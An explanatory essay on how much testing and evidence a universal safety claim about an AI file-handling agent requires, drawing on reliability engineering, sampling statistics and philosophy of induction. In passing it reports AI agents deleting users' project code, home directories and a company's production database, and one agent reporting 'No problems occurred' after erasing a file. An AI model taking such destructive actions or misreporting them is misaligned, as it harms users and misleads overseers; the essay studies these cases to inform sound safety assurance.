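# How much reliability a universal safety claim about an AI model should require before it is trusted

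## What does "the model never does this" claim?

A universal safety claim about an AI model is a claim that the model never exhibits a given behaviour in a stated domain. One example is "This assistant never deletes a user's files without permission." Philosophers have argued that claims without exceptions need better evidence than everyday judgements do, but they disagree about why and by how much. Engineers who certify reactor shutdown systems and aircraft software must likewise decide how much testing and analysis would justify saying that a program will not fail. This is even harder for AI models, because they accept almost any text as input and can respond differently to the same text.

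### An assistant that handles files

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that renames files, tidies folders, edits documents and runs programs on its customers' computers. Such a system is an *agent*, which combines a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply) with a *harness*, the ordinary software that carries out the commands the model writes. Before release, the company runs the assistant on 10,000 test tasks. A *grader*, the person or program that decides whether a test output counts as a failure, finds no unauthorised deletions. The company then announces that the assistant never deletes a user's files without permission, and customers go on to give it 10 million tasks, 1,000 times as many as in the test.

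The company is invented, but real agents have failed in this way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, 158 of them confirmed cases of harm. One user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project code. Another agent tried to remove a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because "~" also stands for that directory. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (November 2026) reports that the AI also deleted a year of lecture notes. Public reports don't include the number of tasks that went well, so they show that the behaviour happens but not how often.

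### Four readings of "never"

The company's announcement could mean any of four things, and they differ enormously in strength.

| Reading | Applied to the assistant | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| No possible failure | No input in the domain could lead to an unauthorised deletion | One input with any chance of leading to a deletion, even if no customer ever sends it |
| No failure in use | No unauthorised deletion will occur in the 10 million tasks | One deletion among them |
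| Bounded failure rate | The chance of an unauthorised deletion on one task is below a stated number, say one in a million | A true chance at or above that number |
| No failure seen | The 10,000 tests turned up no unauthorised deletion | A deletion that the grader noticed |

A weak reading of the claim can hold while a stronger one fails, as a short calculation shows. The *failure rate*, *p*, is the probability that the model shows the behaviour on one task drawn from the domain. If one task doesn't affect the next, the probability of no failures in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

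An assistant that deletes files without permission once in 10,000 tasks has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, so "no failure seen" can easily be true of it even though its rate is a hundred times the one-in-a-million bound. Customers could expect about 1,000 such deletions in 10 million tasks. A much better assistant, with a rate of one in 2 million, meets the bound, but about five deletions should still be expected in 10 million tasks, and the chance of none is under 1%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make the same calculation in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* for a service that answers a million queries a day, which produces about one harmful output a day if its rate is one per million. An assistant with a rate of one in a billion would very probably complete all 10 million tasks without a deletion, though one would still be possible.

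The ranking is not strict, because luck can affect which claims turn out to be true. The assistant that fails at a rate of one in 2 million tasks would have about a 1 in 150 chance of completing its 10 million tasks without a failure, and "no failure in use" would then be true of a model that was capable of failing. A developer can also avoid the word "never", as OpenAI does when it describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly less likely" to take potentially destructive actions.

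Safety engineers have distinguished two of these readings for decades. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant. It has two parts, and either can shut the reactor down. The primary part runs on about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no faults, so the requirement was a bounded failure rate of no more than one failure per thousand demands. The secondary part is hard-wired and simple enough that its engineers might have claimed it had no design faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby call this "perfection", meaning that a system will not fail however much it is used. They avoid "correctness" because that would cover every detail of the requirements, whereas perfection concerns only the critical failures. An AI assistant could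 make mistakes in half its spreadsheets and still be perfect with respect to deletion.

### What sampling does to the strongest reading

A large language model belongs on the complicated side of the Sizewell division, and its way of producing text adds a difficulty that reactor software does not have. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every *token* (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the response is complete. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

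Suppose a prompt can lead a model to write a destructive command of five tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 90% in turn. The probability of the whole command is the product of these, about one in 25,000. Most of the improbability comes from the first two tokens; once the model has produced them, it completes the command about 40% of the time. A tester who tried this prompt once would almost certainly not see the command.

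The last step of the model's calculation, the softmax function, gives every token a probability above zero, so in theory any possible command could appear in reply to any prompt. Nazeri and colleagues conclude that the probability of harmful outputs is rarely exactly zero even after training against them, and Angell and colleagues found prompts that drew a harmful reply only after 10,000 or more attempts. A claim of "no possible failure" is therefore false for almost any model that samples in this way. Nobody needs a guarantee that strict, because a probability of one in a trillion trillion is above zero but too small for a customer to worry about.

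There are exceptions, because the software can discard unlikely tokens before the draw, which makes some responses impossible, or always take the most likely token, a setting known as temperature 0. Even temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer twice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a September 2025 experiment in which 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 gave 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The answers varied because a server handles requests in batches whose size depends on the load, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. After the researchers rewrote the routines to keep that order constant, all 1,000 answers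 were identical, but producing them took longer. Customers cannot always choose such settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to leave the sampling parameters out of their requests.

A repeatable answer would settle only one prompt, because the assistant may always delete files in response to another prompt that nobody has tried. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which presents a method for steering models away from unsafe outputs, disclaims any worst-case guarantee because that would require a perfect classifier for all possible prompts and responses, and the data for training one are finite. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) regard failures somewhere in so large a space of inputs as inevitable, and they certify probabilities instead. Their sample specification is that a response to a prompt from a given set of harm-eliciting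 prompts is safe with probability at least 0.99. This bounds the failure rate, but the same bound applied to the assistant's ordinary work would permit 100,000 deletions in 10 million tasks.

### What "never" covers

The *domain of the claim* is the set of inputs, tools, users, model versions and dates that "never" covers. A claim that doesn't state its domain is close to meaningless, because the same model can behave very differently under different conditions.

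What a model does can depend on its tools and settings. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explaining a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when users had given the agent full access and run it without a *sandbox*, a barrier that limits which files a program can reach. The model would try to redefine the home directory as a temporary folder and then delete the real home directory by mistake. Users also differ in how much they let an agent do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask before it acts, but some programmers prefer to let it work alone to save time (Fortune, 2026).

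A claim that names only the model leaves out much of what goes wrong. Zhong and colleagues counted the model as a cause in 168 of their 290 reports and the harness in 218, and many reports involved both. Some harnesses blocked the usual delete command but not its Python equivalent. In 28 reports, the user's instructions were lost from the model's working text when a long session was shortened, so the claim's domain should also include task length.

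Inputs matter just as much. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request can shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that 34 models had a mean high-risk error rate of 12.0% per medical question, which fell to 2.6% when the models also received clean evidence. The error rate of those models therefore depends on what they are given. The University of York's guidance on machine-learned components, *Verification of the learned model*, accordingly requires evidence on all the defined operating scenarios in the defined operating environment.

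The behaviour needs an equally careful definition. Overwriting was more common than deletion in the cases that Zhong and colleagues classified (44% against 39%), and an assistant that empties a file has not strictly deleted it. It is also unclear what counts as a user's files. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* recounts how a coding agent erased the production database of a small company, PocketOS, and its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. The makers of the file assistant might limit their claim to the first 10 million tasks that one fixed model version carries out for customers making ordinary requests, using file tools and a command line on the customer's own computer, with approval prompts switched on. A narrower domain would make the claim easier to support but less useful to customers outside it, such as those who switch the approval prompts off.

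### Three things "reliability" can mean

An assistant's reliability can mean how often it fails. Engineers usually use the word this way, though they include more than a single rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other industries to divide reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning how bad the failures are. The paper leaves safety out of its overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. For a universal safety claim, the relevant figure is the failure rate for the one behaviour the claim covers.

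"Reliability" can also describe the evidence, meaning how often a test, grader or judge gives the right verdict on a single case. Rabanser and colleagues use a language model to judge whether an agent broke a rule. Nazeri and colleagues allow the grader to be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Any of these can err, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that verdicts on agents vary with the judge and the sample of tasks.

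A grader can raise a *false alarm*, reporting a failure when the model did nothing wrong, or make a *missed failure*, passing an output in which the model did the forbidden thing. If the assistant's grader raises a false alarm once in 1,000 harmless outputs, it will report about ten deletions in 10,000 tests of an assistant that never deleted anything. If it misses one real deletion in five, a test set containing a single deletion has a 20% chance of coming out clean. A single accuracy figure hides both kinds of error. With one real deletion among the 10,000 outputs, a grader that passed everything would be right 99.99% of the time but catch no deletions. Missed failures are a real risk when a model handles files. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file, and a grader that looked only at such reports would miss the deletion.

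The remaining sense is the probability that the claim itself is true. Littlewood and Rushby separate uncertainty "in the world" from uncertainty "about the world". The next toss of a coin is uncertain in the first way, even if the coin is known to be fair. Whether the coin is fair is uncertain in the second way, and tossing it many times reduces that uncertainty. The assistant's failure rate is like the coin's bias, in that people can learn about it by testing without changing it. In *Reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby applies the idea to whether software is perfect. Someone who doesn't believe that a piece of software is perfect may still concede that it might be, and may think this more probable the more the software has been checked.

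A claim's *prior probability* is its probability before some evidence comes in, and its *posterior probability* is its probability once that evidence is taken into account. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, track this change as a program keeps running without failure. A posterior probability differs from a *confidence level*, which is how often a statistical procedure would give a correct bound if someone repeated it many times, so a 95% confidence level does not make a claim 95% probable.

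In a simplified case, 50 of 100 assistants never delete files without permission anywhere in the domain, and the other 50 do so once in 10,000 tasks. Each takes the 10,000 tests, and the grader makes no mistakes. All 50 sound assistants pass, and so do about 18 of the flawed ones. The probability that a randomly chosen assistant is sound therefore rises from a prior of 50% to a posterior of 50 out of 68, or about 73%, if it passes. If the flawed assistants instead fail only once in a million tasks, about 99% of them pass, and the posterior probability is 50.3%. The company would then learn almost nothing from the tests about which kind it has, although a flawed assistant would make about ten unauthorised deletions in 10 million tasks.

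## Why does a universal claim need better evidence than an everyday judgement?

The calculation for the 100 assistants assumed that the grader makes no mistakes. If the grader can err, its errors are much more likely to undermine a claim about every case than a claim about one case, because the first requires every verdict to be right. Philosophers developed this argument in a dispute about their own evidence, much of which consists of judgements about imaginary cases.

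### Theories that one case can overturn

On one old theory of knowledge, a person knows something exactly when they believe it, it is true, and they have good reason to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) retells the example that Edmund Gettier used against this theory in 1963. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good reason for it, but nearly all philosophers judge that he doesn't know it.

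An *intuition* is an immediate judgement that people make about a case without consulting a theory. Some theories are false if even one intuition against them is right, however many other cases they fit. Weinberg (2016), in *Experimental Philosophy, Noisy Intuitions, and Messy Inferences*, calls these theories *exception-intolerant*. Philosophers strongly prefer them, and would see little value in showing only that almost all knowledge is justified true belief. The claim that an assistant never deletes files without permission is also exception-intolerant.

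Weinberg belongs to a group of experimental philosophers who survey people about cases like Smith's and have questioned whether intuitions can support theories. In the 2016 paper, Weinberg finds it highly plausible that intuitions are reliable on the whole, but argues that a reliable source can still be unfit for a particular job.

### Two devices for telling acids from bases

Weinberg's main example is an imaginary device that correctly identifies 95 of every 100 acids and 95 of every 100 bases. It always gives the same answer for the same sample, so a second reading adds nothing. Suppose a chemist has 15 samples and no idea which are acids, so that all 2¹⁵ (32,768) possible combinations of acids and bases are equally likely. The device then reads "acid" for all 15.

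Suppose a device that is right 95% of the time reads all 15 of a chemist's samples as acids. The only hypothesis that fits every reading is that all the samples are acids, but this is true only if the device was right all 15 times. The probability of that is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. The chemist should be 95% sure that any one sample is an acid, but should also think that at least one of them probably isn't.

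All the hypotheses started out equally likely, and the readings still made the all-acid hypothesis at least 19 times as likely as any other. But 15 hypotheses differ from the readings on one sample and 105 differ on two. Together, these have a probability of about 50%, slightly more than the all-acid hypothesis, which fits every reading. The device has narrowed 32,768 possibilities to 121 that together have 96% of the probability, and it cannot narrow them further.

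Weinberg's other device is right only 51% of the time, but the chemist could end up trusting it more than the better device because its errors are random. Each new reading of a sample is independent, and the device mistakes acids for bases no more often than the reverse, so the chemist can read each sample many times and go with the majority. By the Condorcet jury theorem, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of readings grows. About 6,800 readings would make the verdict on one sample 95% reliable. With about 18,000 readings of each sample, the chemist could be 95% sure that all 15 verdicts were right, which the better device could never achieve.

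Running an automated grader several times on the same output will help if it sometimes overlooks a deletion by chance, but not if it doesn't recognise deletions carried out through Python, because it will miss those every time.

### How reliable each verdict must be

If a source has reliability *r*, meaning each verdict is right with probability *r*, and its errors are independent, all *n* verdicts are right with probability *r*ⁿ. For that probability to reach 95%, *r* must be at least the *n*th root of 0.95.

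| Number of cases | Chance that all verdicts are right, at 95% each | Reliability per case needed for 95% overall | Errors this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.95 | 1 in 20 |
| 5 | 77% | 0.9898 | 1 in 98 |
| 15 | 46% | 0.9966 | 1 in 293 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.9995 | 1 in 1,950 |
| 10,000 | Effectively zero | 0.999995 | 1 in 195,000 |

If a claim covers ten times as many cases, the error rate must be about ten times lower to keep the same chance that every judgement is correct. A grader that is right 99.9% of the time would be excellent for checking a single output, but it has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of judging all 10,000 of the assistant's test outputs correctly. Even a reliability of 0.999995 would support only the verdicts on outputs the company has already tested, not a claim about the 10 million tasks that customers will set.

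The choice of 95% is a convention. Weinberg suggests that 80% is probably too permissive a standard for accepting a philosophical theory, and a chemist using the 95% device falls below even that standard with five samples. The right threshold also depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

These figures depend heavily on the example's assumption that all combinations start out equally likely. If the samples came instead from a supplier 99% of whose products are acids, the same device's reading of "acid" would be right about 99.95% of the time, and 15 such readings would all be right with a probability of about 99%. Unauthorised deletions are rare too, which helps the assistant's makers in the same way. Suppose an assistant deletes files without permission once in 10,000 tasks, and a grader misses one deletion in five but never raises a false alarm. In 10,000 tests the grader will miss 0.2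 deletions on average. If it passes every output, there is about an 82% chance that every output was harmless, even though the grader is far less than 99.9995% reliable at spotting deletions. So *r* should stand for how sure one ought to be of each verdict given everything else one knows. It equals the source's own accuracy only when, as in Weinberg's example, acid and base were equally likely to begin with.

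The calculation also requires that the device's errors on different samples are independent, and that the chemist gains nothing by re-reading a sample. The 51% device shows how much changes when re-reading helps.

### Right more often than wrong

In ordinary speech, a reliable source is one that is usually right. *The “unreliability” of epistemic intuitions* (2014), a reply to Kenneth Boyd and Jennifer Nagel's defence of intuitions in *The Reliability of Epistemic Intuitions*, distinguishes this *baseline accuracy* from *trustworthiness*. It grants that intuitions are probably right more often than wrong, but the critics had been attacking their trustworthiness, for which baseline accuracy is perhaps necessary but nowhere near sufficient. Weinberg's devices illustrate the difference. A chemist can trust the 95% device about one sample, but not about the claim that covers all 15. With enough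 readings, a chemist can trust even the 51% device about both.

Weinberg thinks philosophers are in the position of the chemist with the 95% device. In many areas, intuitions have perhaps narrowed the rival theories to a fairly small number, but the differences among those that remain are subtle. When a case doesn't fit a theory, its defenders often reply that the theory still has the best overall fit. But philosophers have no agreed way to score such misses, and Weinberg is not sure that anyone has ever conceded that an opponent's theory fit better. One solution would be to accept theories that tolerate exceptions.

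Weinberg refers readers to Nado (2015), *Intuition, philosophical theorizing, and the threat of skepticism*, for more on what such exacting theories demand of philosophers' methods. In *Who Wants to Know?* (2019), Nado gives a different reason for asking more, based on who is making the claim. Nado argues that professional inquirers have obligations that go beyond what knowledge requires. Many experiments call for double-blinding, in which neither the participants nor the researchers who deal with them know who is getting the treatment. Nado thinks it would be too demanding to expect this of a person wondering whether a cold remedy worked.

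Some philosophers explain such differences by saying that the standard for knowledge varies. According to *contextualism*, it varies with the conversation in which someone uses the word "know". According to *subject-sensitive invariantism*, it varies with the practical situation of the person who is said to know. Nado finds neither explanation adequate and concludes that knowledge is not the only state worth studying. A scientist may need better evidence than a passer-by even when both know the same thing.

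Nado's argument and Weinberg's can apply separately. A customer who has used the file assistant every day for a year might know, in the ordinary sense, that it is safe on their own computer. The company would owe its customers more careful checks before making even that modest claim. But if the customer posts online that the assistant never deletes anyone's files, that claim is as broad as the company's, and the multiplication of errors affects it equally, regardless of the customer's profession.

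### Would the doubt spread to all judgement?

Defenders of intuition have two main answers to the critics, one about evidence and one about how far the doubt would spread. In *The Reliability of Epistemic Intuitions*, Boyd and Nagel (2013) give the first, arguing that there is good reason to expect people's sense of who knows what to be accurate. "Know" is the eighth most common verb in English, and every language in a broad worldwide sample has a word for it. People who can tell who knows where the food is, or which informant to believe, compete and cooperate better.

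Boyd and Nagel also find the survey evidence against intuition weak. In 2001 Weinberg and two colleagues reported that people of East Asian heritage were much more likely than Westerners to say that characters like Smith have knowledge, but later studies of multicultural groups in North America and Britain found no such difference. The order of the questions does affect some answers. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) asked people about a man who doesn't know that he has a brain implant which gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. More of them said that he knew the temperature if they had just read about someone who claimed to know the result of a coin toss from a "special feeling". But Wright (2010) found that people feel less confident about the cases on which their answers shift, so low confidence can serve as a warning. More recently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia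 of Philosophy, Joshua Knobe argued in a 2021 review of the research that intuitions are surprisingly stable across cultures, sexes, levels of education and orders of presentation.

The other answer is that people who reject intuition will have to reject much else. Perception can be manipulated too, and Boyd and Nagel quote Ernest Sosa's conclusion that this is a reason to use intuition carefully, not to think it useless. David Sosa (2006), in *Scepticism about intuition*, doubts that scepticism about intuition is any more reasonable than scepticism about perception, memory or introspection. Williamson (2004), in *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement*, holds that what philosophers call intuitions are ordinary judgements, not the work of a special faculty. On this view, realising that a neighbour doesn't know about a change to the bin collection takes the same ability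 that a philosopher uses to judge Smith's case, so a general reason to distrust the philosopher would also be a reason to distrust everybody else.

Critics of intuition also have trouble arguing against it without relying on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that claims about what counts as a good reason seem to rest on intuition. A defence of intuition is circular too, but if circular defences are never acceptable, then perception and memory have no acceptable defence either.

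### Testing the reply that only the demanding use is in doubt

Weinberg's argument avoids most of this, because it doesn't lower confidence in any single judgement. The chemist who doubts that all 15 samples are acids is still 95% sure that each one is. Similarly, a philosopher can trust the verdict on Smith, and the neighbour can trust everyday judgements about who knows what, while both doubt a theory that needs many such verdicts to all be right. *Experimental philosophy 2.0* (2016) also distinguishes criticising philosophers' methods from denying that intuitions produce justified belief.

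The doubt also applies to some ordinary claims, though, because people make universal claims outside philosophy too. For example, a shopper might glance at a dozen eggs and say that none is cracked. If the shopper should be 95% sure of each egg and the errors are independent, the probability that all 12 are sound is only 54%. This is not a reason to distrust eyesight in general. A shopper who needed 12 sound eggs would open the box and turn each one over, which is roughly what Weinberg wants philosophers to do with their cases.

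The demanding use is also narrower than "philosophical theory" suggests, since supporting such a theory takes many correct verdicts and refuting it takes one. If the verdict on Smith is 95% reliable, the theory that knowledge is justified true belief is in serious trouble on the strength of that case alone. (The same errors will sometimes yield a false counterexample to a true theory, which makes the method *error-fragile*: one mistaken verdict can do lasting damage.)

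Boyd and Nagel could still win the argument if intuitions are accurate enough. At 99.9% accuracy per case, a theory that depends on 15 independent verdicts has a 98.5% chance of getting them all right. Their evidence doesn't establish an accuracy figure, because it mostly concerns agreement, and people can agree on an error. As they note themselves, unrealistic optimism about one's own future is widespread. A chemist can measure a device's accuracy by testing it on known acids. Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* discusses several critics who hold that intuitions can't be checked this way, because philosophers have no independent list of the right answers. But AI developers can check a grader this way, by planting known deletions among the test outputs and counting how many it catches.

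In 2007 Weinberg proposed a different test of trustworthiness: people should trust a fallible source only if they are reasonably able to detect and correct its errors. Weinberg called sources that fail this test "hopeless" and counted intuition among them. *A Modest Response to Empirical Skepticism About Intuitions* (2014) offers an alternative principle and argues that it better fits people's actual practices. *Some hope for intuitions* (2010) argues that a source can provide evidence without meeting Weinberg's condition, and that intuitions come close to meeting it anyway if they are reliable. The 95% device supports the claim that a source can provide evidence without meeting the condition, because it eliminated most of the 32,768 combinations even though nobody can catch its errors by re-reading. But without a way to correct those errors, the chemist can't get from a short list to a single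 exceptionless claim.

### When one cause explains every case

Some everyday universal claims can be trusted on very little evidence. A householder who finds that the lights in the kitchen, bathroom and hall have gone out at once concludes that every light in the house is out. This is usually right, because a power cut would explain the three failures and would put out the other lights too.

Weinberg's example excludes explanations of this sort. If all 32,768 combinations are equally likely, the chemist learns nothing about the fifteenth sample from knowing that the other 14 are acids. Suppose instead that the chemist had poured all 15 samples from one bottle, which was as likely to hold an acid as a base. The samples would then be either all acids or all bases. If the device's errors are independent, 15 readings of "acid" make the odds about 15 billion billion to one that the bottle holds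 an acid, because a base would require 15 mistakes in a row. If the device makes the same mistake on every portion of the same liquid, 15 readings provide no more evidence than one, and the probability that all the samples are acids is 95%, which is still far above 46%.

Even a small initial chance of a common cause is enough to reverse Weinberg's result. Suppose there is a 1% chance beforehand that the chemist's samples came from a single bottle, and a 99% chance that they are unrelated. The probability of fifteen "acid" readings is 1 in 32,768 if the samples are unrelated, but 46% if they all came from a bottle of acid. If the errors are independent, the readings raise the probability of a single bottle from 1% to nearly 99%, and the probability that every sample is an acid to 99.3%.

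If we are 95% sure that each of 15 samples is an acid, the probability that they all are depends on how the possible errors are related. It could be as low as 25% if no two errors ever occur together, because the 15 chances of 5% then add up to 75%. It could be as high as 95% if the errors always occur together. For 10,000 cases, a probability of 0.999995 for each is always enough for 95% overall, however the errors are related, because 10,000 chances of one in 200,000 add up to 5% at most, but it isn't always necessary.

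Philosophers who think intuitions come from people's mastery of concepts could use this against Weinberg. If someone's verdicts about knowledge all come from a sound grasp of the concept, they will tend to be right together, and treating their errors as independent will make the theory look less well supported than it is. But a flawed grasp would make many of the verdicts wrong at once, and their agreement would not reveal the mistake.

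The assistant's test results can share a cause too. If the operating system refuses every deletion that the user has not approved, that explains all 10,000 harmless outputs, and the company can check one mechanism instead of 10,000 separate verdicts. A shared model is a weaker connection between the outputs, because a model can behave safely on one task and not on the next. The cause must also apply to every case in the domain. A harness that blocks only the usual delete command would pass every test in which the model tried only that command, but it would not stop the model from deleting files another way.

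## Can enough good cases make a universal claim probable?

Even if the grader judges all 10,000 test outputs correctly, the company's claim also covers 10 million tasks that nobody has run yet. Reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones is called *induction*. Its simplest form goes from "some As are B" to "all As are B". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* describes a criterion, named after Jean Nicod, on which every A that is also B confirms the generalisation. By this criterion, each harmless task would support the company's claim.

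The criterion leaves open how much each case counts. Norton (2002), in *A Survey of Inductive Generalization*, points out that one instance is sometimes enough to establish a generalisation, while many instances sometimes give it only slender support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* illustrates the difference with passengers on a bus. If one seated passenger is moving north, they all are. Even if the first 20 passengers were born on prime-numbered days of the month, though, the next one may well not have been.

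In the eighteenth century David Hume argued that nothing could justify inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones. Logic can't prove that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, because it is possible that they don't, and replying that induction has worked so far assumes what it is meant to prove. Later writers set that problem aside and tried to calculate how likely the remaining cases are to be good, given the good ones already observed.

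### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace represented complete ignorance about how often something succeeds by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally probable. The consequences are easy to derive with random numbers. One random number between 0 and 1 sets the assistant's success rate. Each task then gets its own random number between 0 and 1, and the task counts as good if that number is below the success rate. An assistant with a rate of 0.9 therefore succeeds on 90% of tasks on average.

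All of the first *n* tasks are good exactly when the success rate is the largest of the *n* + 1 numbers drawn. Each number is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability of this is 1/(*n* + 1). By the same reasoning, the probability that *n* + *m* tasks are all good is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the probability that the next *m* tasks will all be good if the first *n* were:

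(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

For a single further task this becomes (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is Laplace's *rule of succession*.

After 10,000 clean tests, the assistant has a 99.99% chance of completing its next task without an unauthorised deletion. Its chance of completing the next 10,000 tasks without one is 50%, and its chance for all 10 million tasks that the claim covers is about 0.1%. To raise the chance for all 10 million to 95%, the company would need about 190 million clean tests, or 19 for every task covered. As the number of tasks covered grows without limit, the probability falls to zero, however many tests the company has run.

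### How "all" ends up with a probability of zero

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap spent most of his time from 1942 until his death in 1970 on an inductive logic that would derive such probabilities from the structure of a language. He had to choose how to assign probabilities before any observations were made. For example, three draws from an urn of red and black balls can produce eight sequences of colours. If all eight are equally probable, drawing a red ball doesn't change the probability that the next ball is red. Weinberg's acid example relies on the same assumption, which Carnap rejected because it rules out learning from experience.

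In 1950, Carnap proposed a measure that instead makes each *number* of red balls equally probable, so zero, one, two and three reds each have a probability of 1/4. Only one sequence contains three reds, so it gets the full 1/4, while the three sequences with two reds get 1/12 each. Uniform sequences therefore start out more probable than mixed ones. One red ball raises the probability that the next is red to 2/3, and a second raises it to 3/4, as in Laplace's rule.

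The measure also gives universal statements about infinitely many things a prior probability of zero. Carnap treated such a statement as an endless list ("*a* is red and *b* is red and ...") and took its probability to be the limit as the number of things grows. With *N* things, the prior probability that all are red is 1/(*N* + 1), so the limit is zero. No finite amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero, because updating only multiplies it by some factor.

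Carnap accepted this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, he avoided the problem by treating the confirmation of a law as the confirmation of its next instance. That would be enough for a customer with one folder to tidy, who needs only the 99.99%. It doesn't help the company, whose claim covers every customer's tasks and has a probability of 0.1%.

Karl Popper, who held that science has no need of induction, reached the same probability of zero by a different argument. Langtry (1977) sets out the steps in *Popper on Induction and Independence*. The probability that everything has some property is the limit of the probability that the first *n* things have it. Each thing is as likely to have the property as any other. Before any evidence comes in, whether one thing has it makes no difference to the probability that another does. The probability for *n*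 things is therefore *pⁿ*, where *p* is the probability for one, and this shrinks to zero as *n* grows unless *p* is exactly 1. For example, if each task had a 99.9999% chance of being harmless, the chance that 10 million were all harmless would be under 0.005%.

The doubtful step is the one about independence. If it is right, 10,000 clean tests give no reason to expect the next task to be clean. Popper accepted this, because he thought a theory that survives severe tests becomes better *corroborated* without becoming more probable. Langtry argues that he could not accept it consistently. "Task 1 is not clean" is equivalent to a universal statement, "Every task, if it is task 1, is not clean." If universal statements have probability zero, so does this one, and so does the corresponding statement about every other task. The probability that at least one task is not clean is then zero, and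 so is the probability that all tasks are clean, even though one of these statements must be true.

A defender of Popper could reply that he never meant independence to cover such contrived statements, which are trivially true of every task but one. But giving up independence would not by itself raise the probability of a universal claim above zero. The probability is still zero under Laplace's assumption, which allows each success to raise the probability of the next.

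Contessa, in *Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws*, also challenges two of the three assumptions in Popper's argument that universal laws have probability zero. *In defence of Popper on the logical possibility of universal laws* (2006) replies that the argument does not depend on an infinite universe, and that Popper was attacking the view that a theory's degree of confirmation is the same as its probability. But *Popper’s measure of corroboration and P(h|b)* (2013) shows that Popper's own formula for corroboration cannot be applied if universal laws have probability zero.

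The assistant will never face infinitely many tasks, but a very large finite domain poses nearly the same problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token prompts. Under Laplace's assumption, no feasible number of tests would give a claim about all of them a noticeable probability.

### Giving "all" some probability from the start

Scientists believe some universal claims because of the instances they have observed. In Norton's example, physicists take every electron to have the same charge because every reliable measurement has given the same result. If inductive logic gives such a belief no probability, the logic may be wrong.

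Laplace's assumption causes the problem because it spreads probability evenly over all success rates between 0 and 1. A rate of exactly 1 therefore gets zero probability, just as a dart that lands at random on a line has no chance of hitting one particular point. We can fix this by giving the universal claim some probability before any evidence comes in.

In 1921, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed a way to give infinitely many possible laws each a probability above zero. They would list the laws from the simplest to the most complex and assign them decreasing probabilities, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so that the total never exceeds one. Popper objected that simple laws rule out more possibilities than complex ones and must therefore be less probable. Every circle is an ellipse, so "planets move in circles" cannot be more probable than "planets move in ellipses".

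That is correct, but the alternative to a circular orbit is a non-circular ellipse, and the rules of probability allow the circle to be more probable than that. Popper thought non-circular ellipses must be more probable because there are more of them, but this treats all possible orbits as equally probable, which Wrinch and Jeffreys had no reason to grant. Likewise, "the assistant never deletes files without permission" can't be more probable than "it deletes files without permission at most once in a million tasks", but it can be more probable than "it sometimes deletes files without permission, but at most once in a million tasks".

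Other repairs changed Carnap's system itself. Jaakko Hintikka's 1966 version first divides the probability among hypotheses about which kinds of thing exist, so that "there are only harmless tasks" gets its own share. Zabell (1996), in *Confirming universal generalizations*, traces the zero probability to one axiom that the logician W. E. Johnson had proposed before Carnap. Under this axiom, the probability that the next case is of a given kind depends only on the number of cases of that kind so far and the total number of cases.

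Suppose 10,000 tests have produced no deletions. Under the axiom, the chance of a deletion on the next task is the same whether all the tests were harmless or thousands of them ended in overwritten files, so a perfect record does not lower that chance any further. Zabell changes the axiom as little as possible, and the resulting system differs from Carnap's only in allowing experience to confirm universal generalisations.

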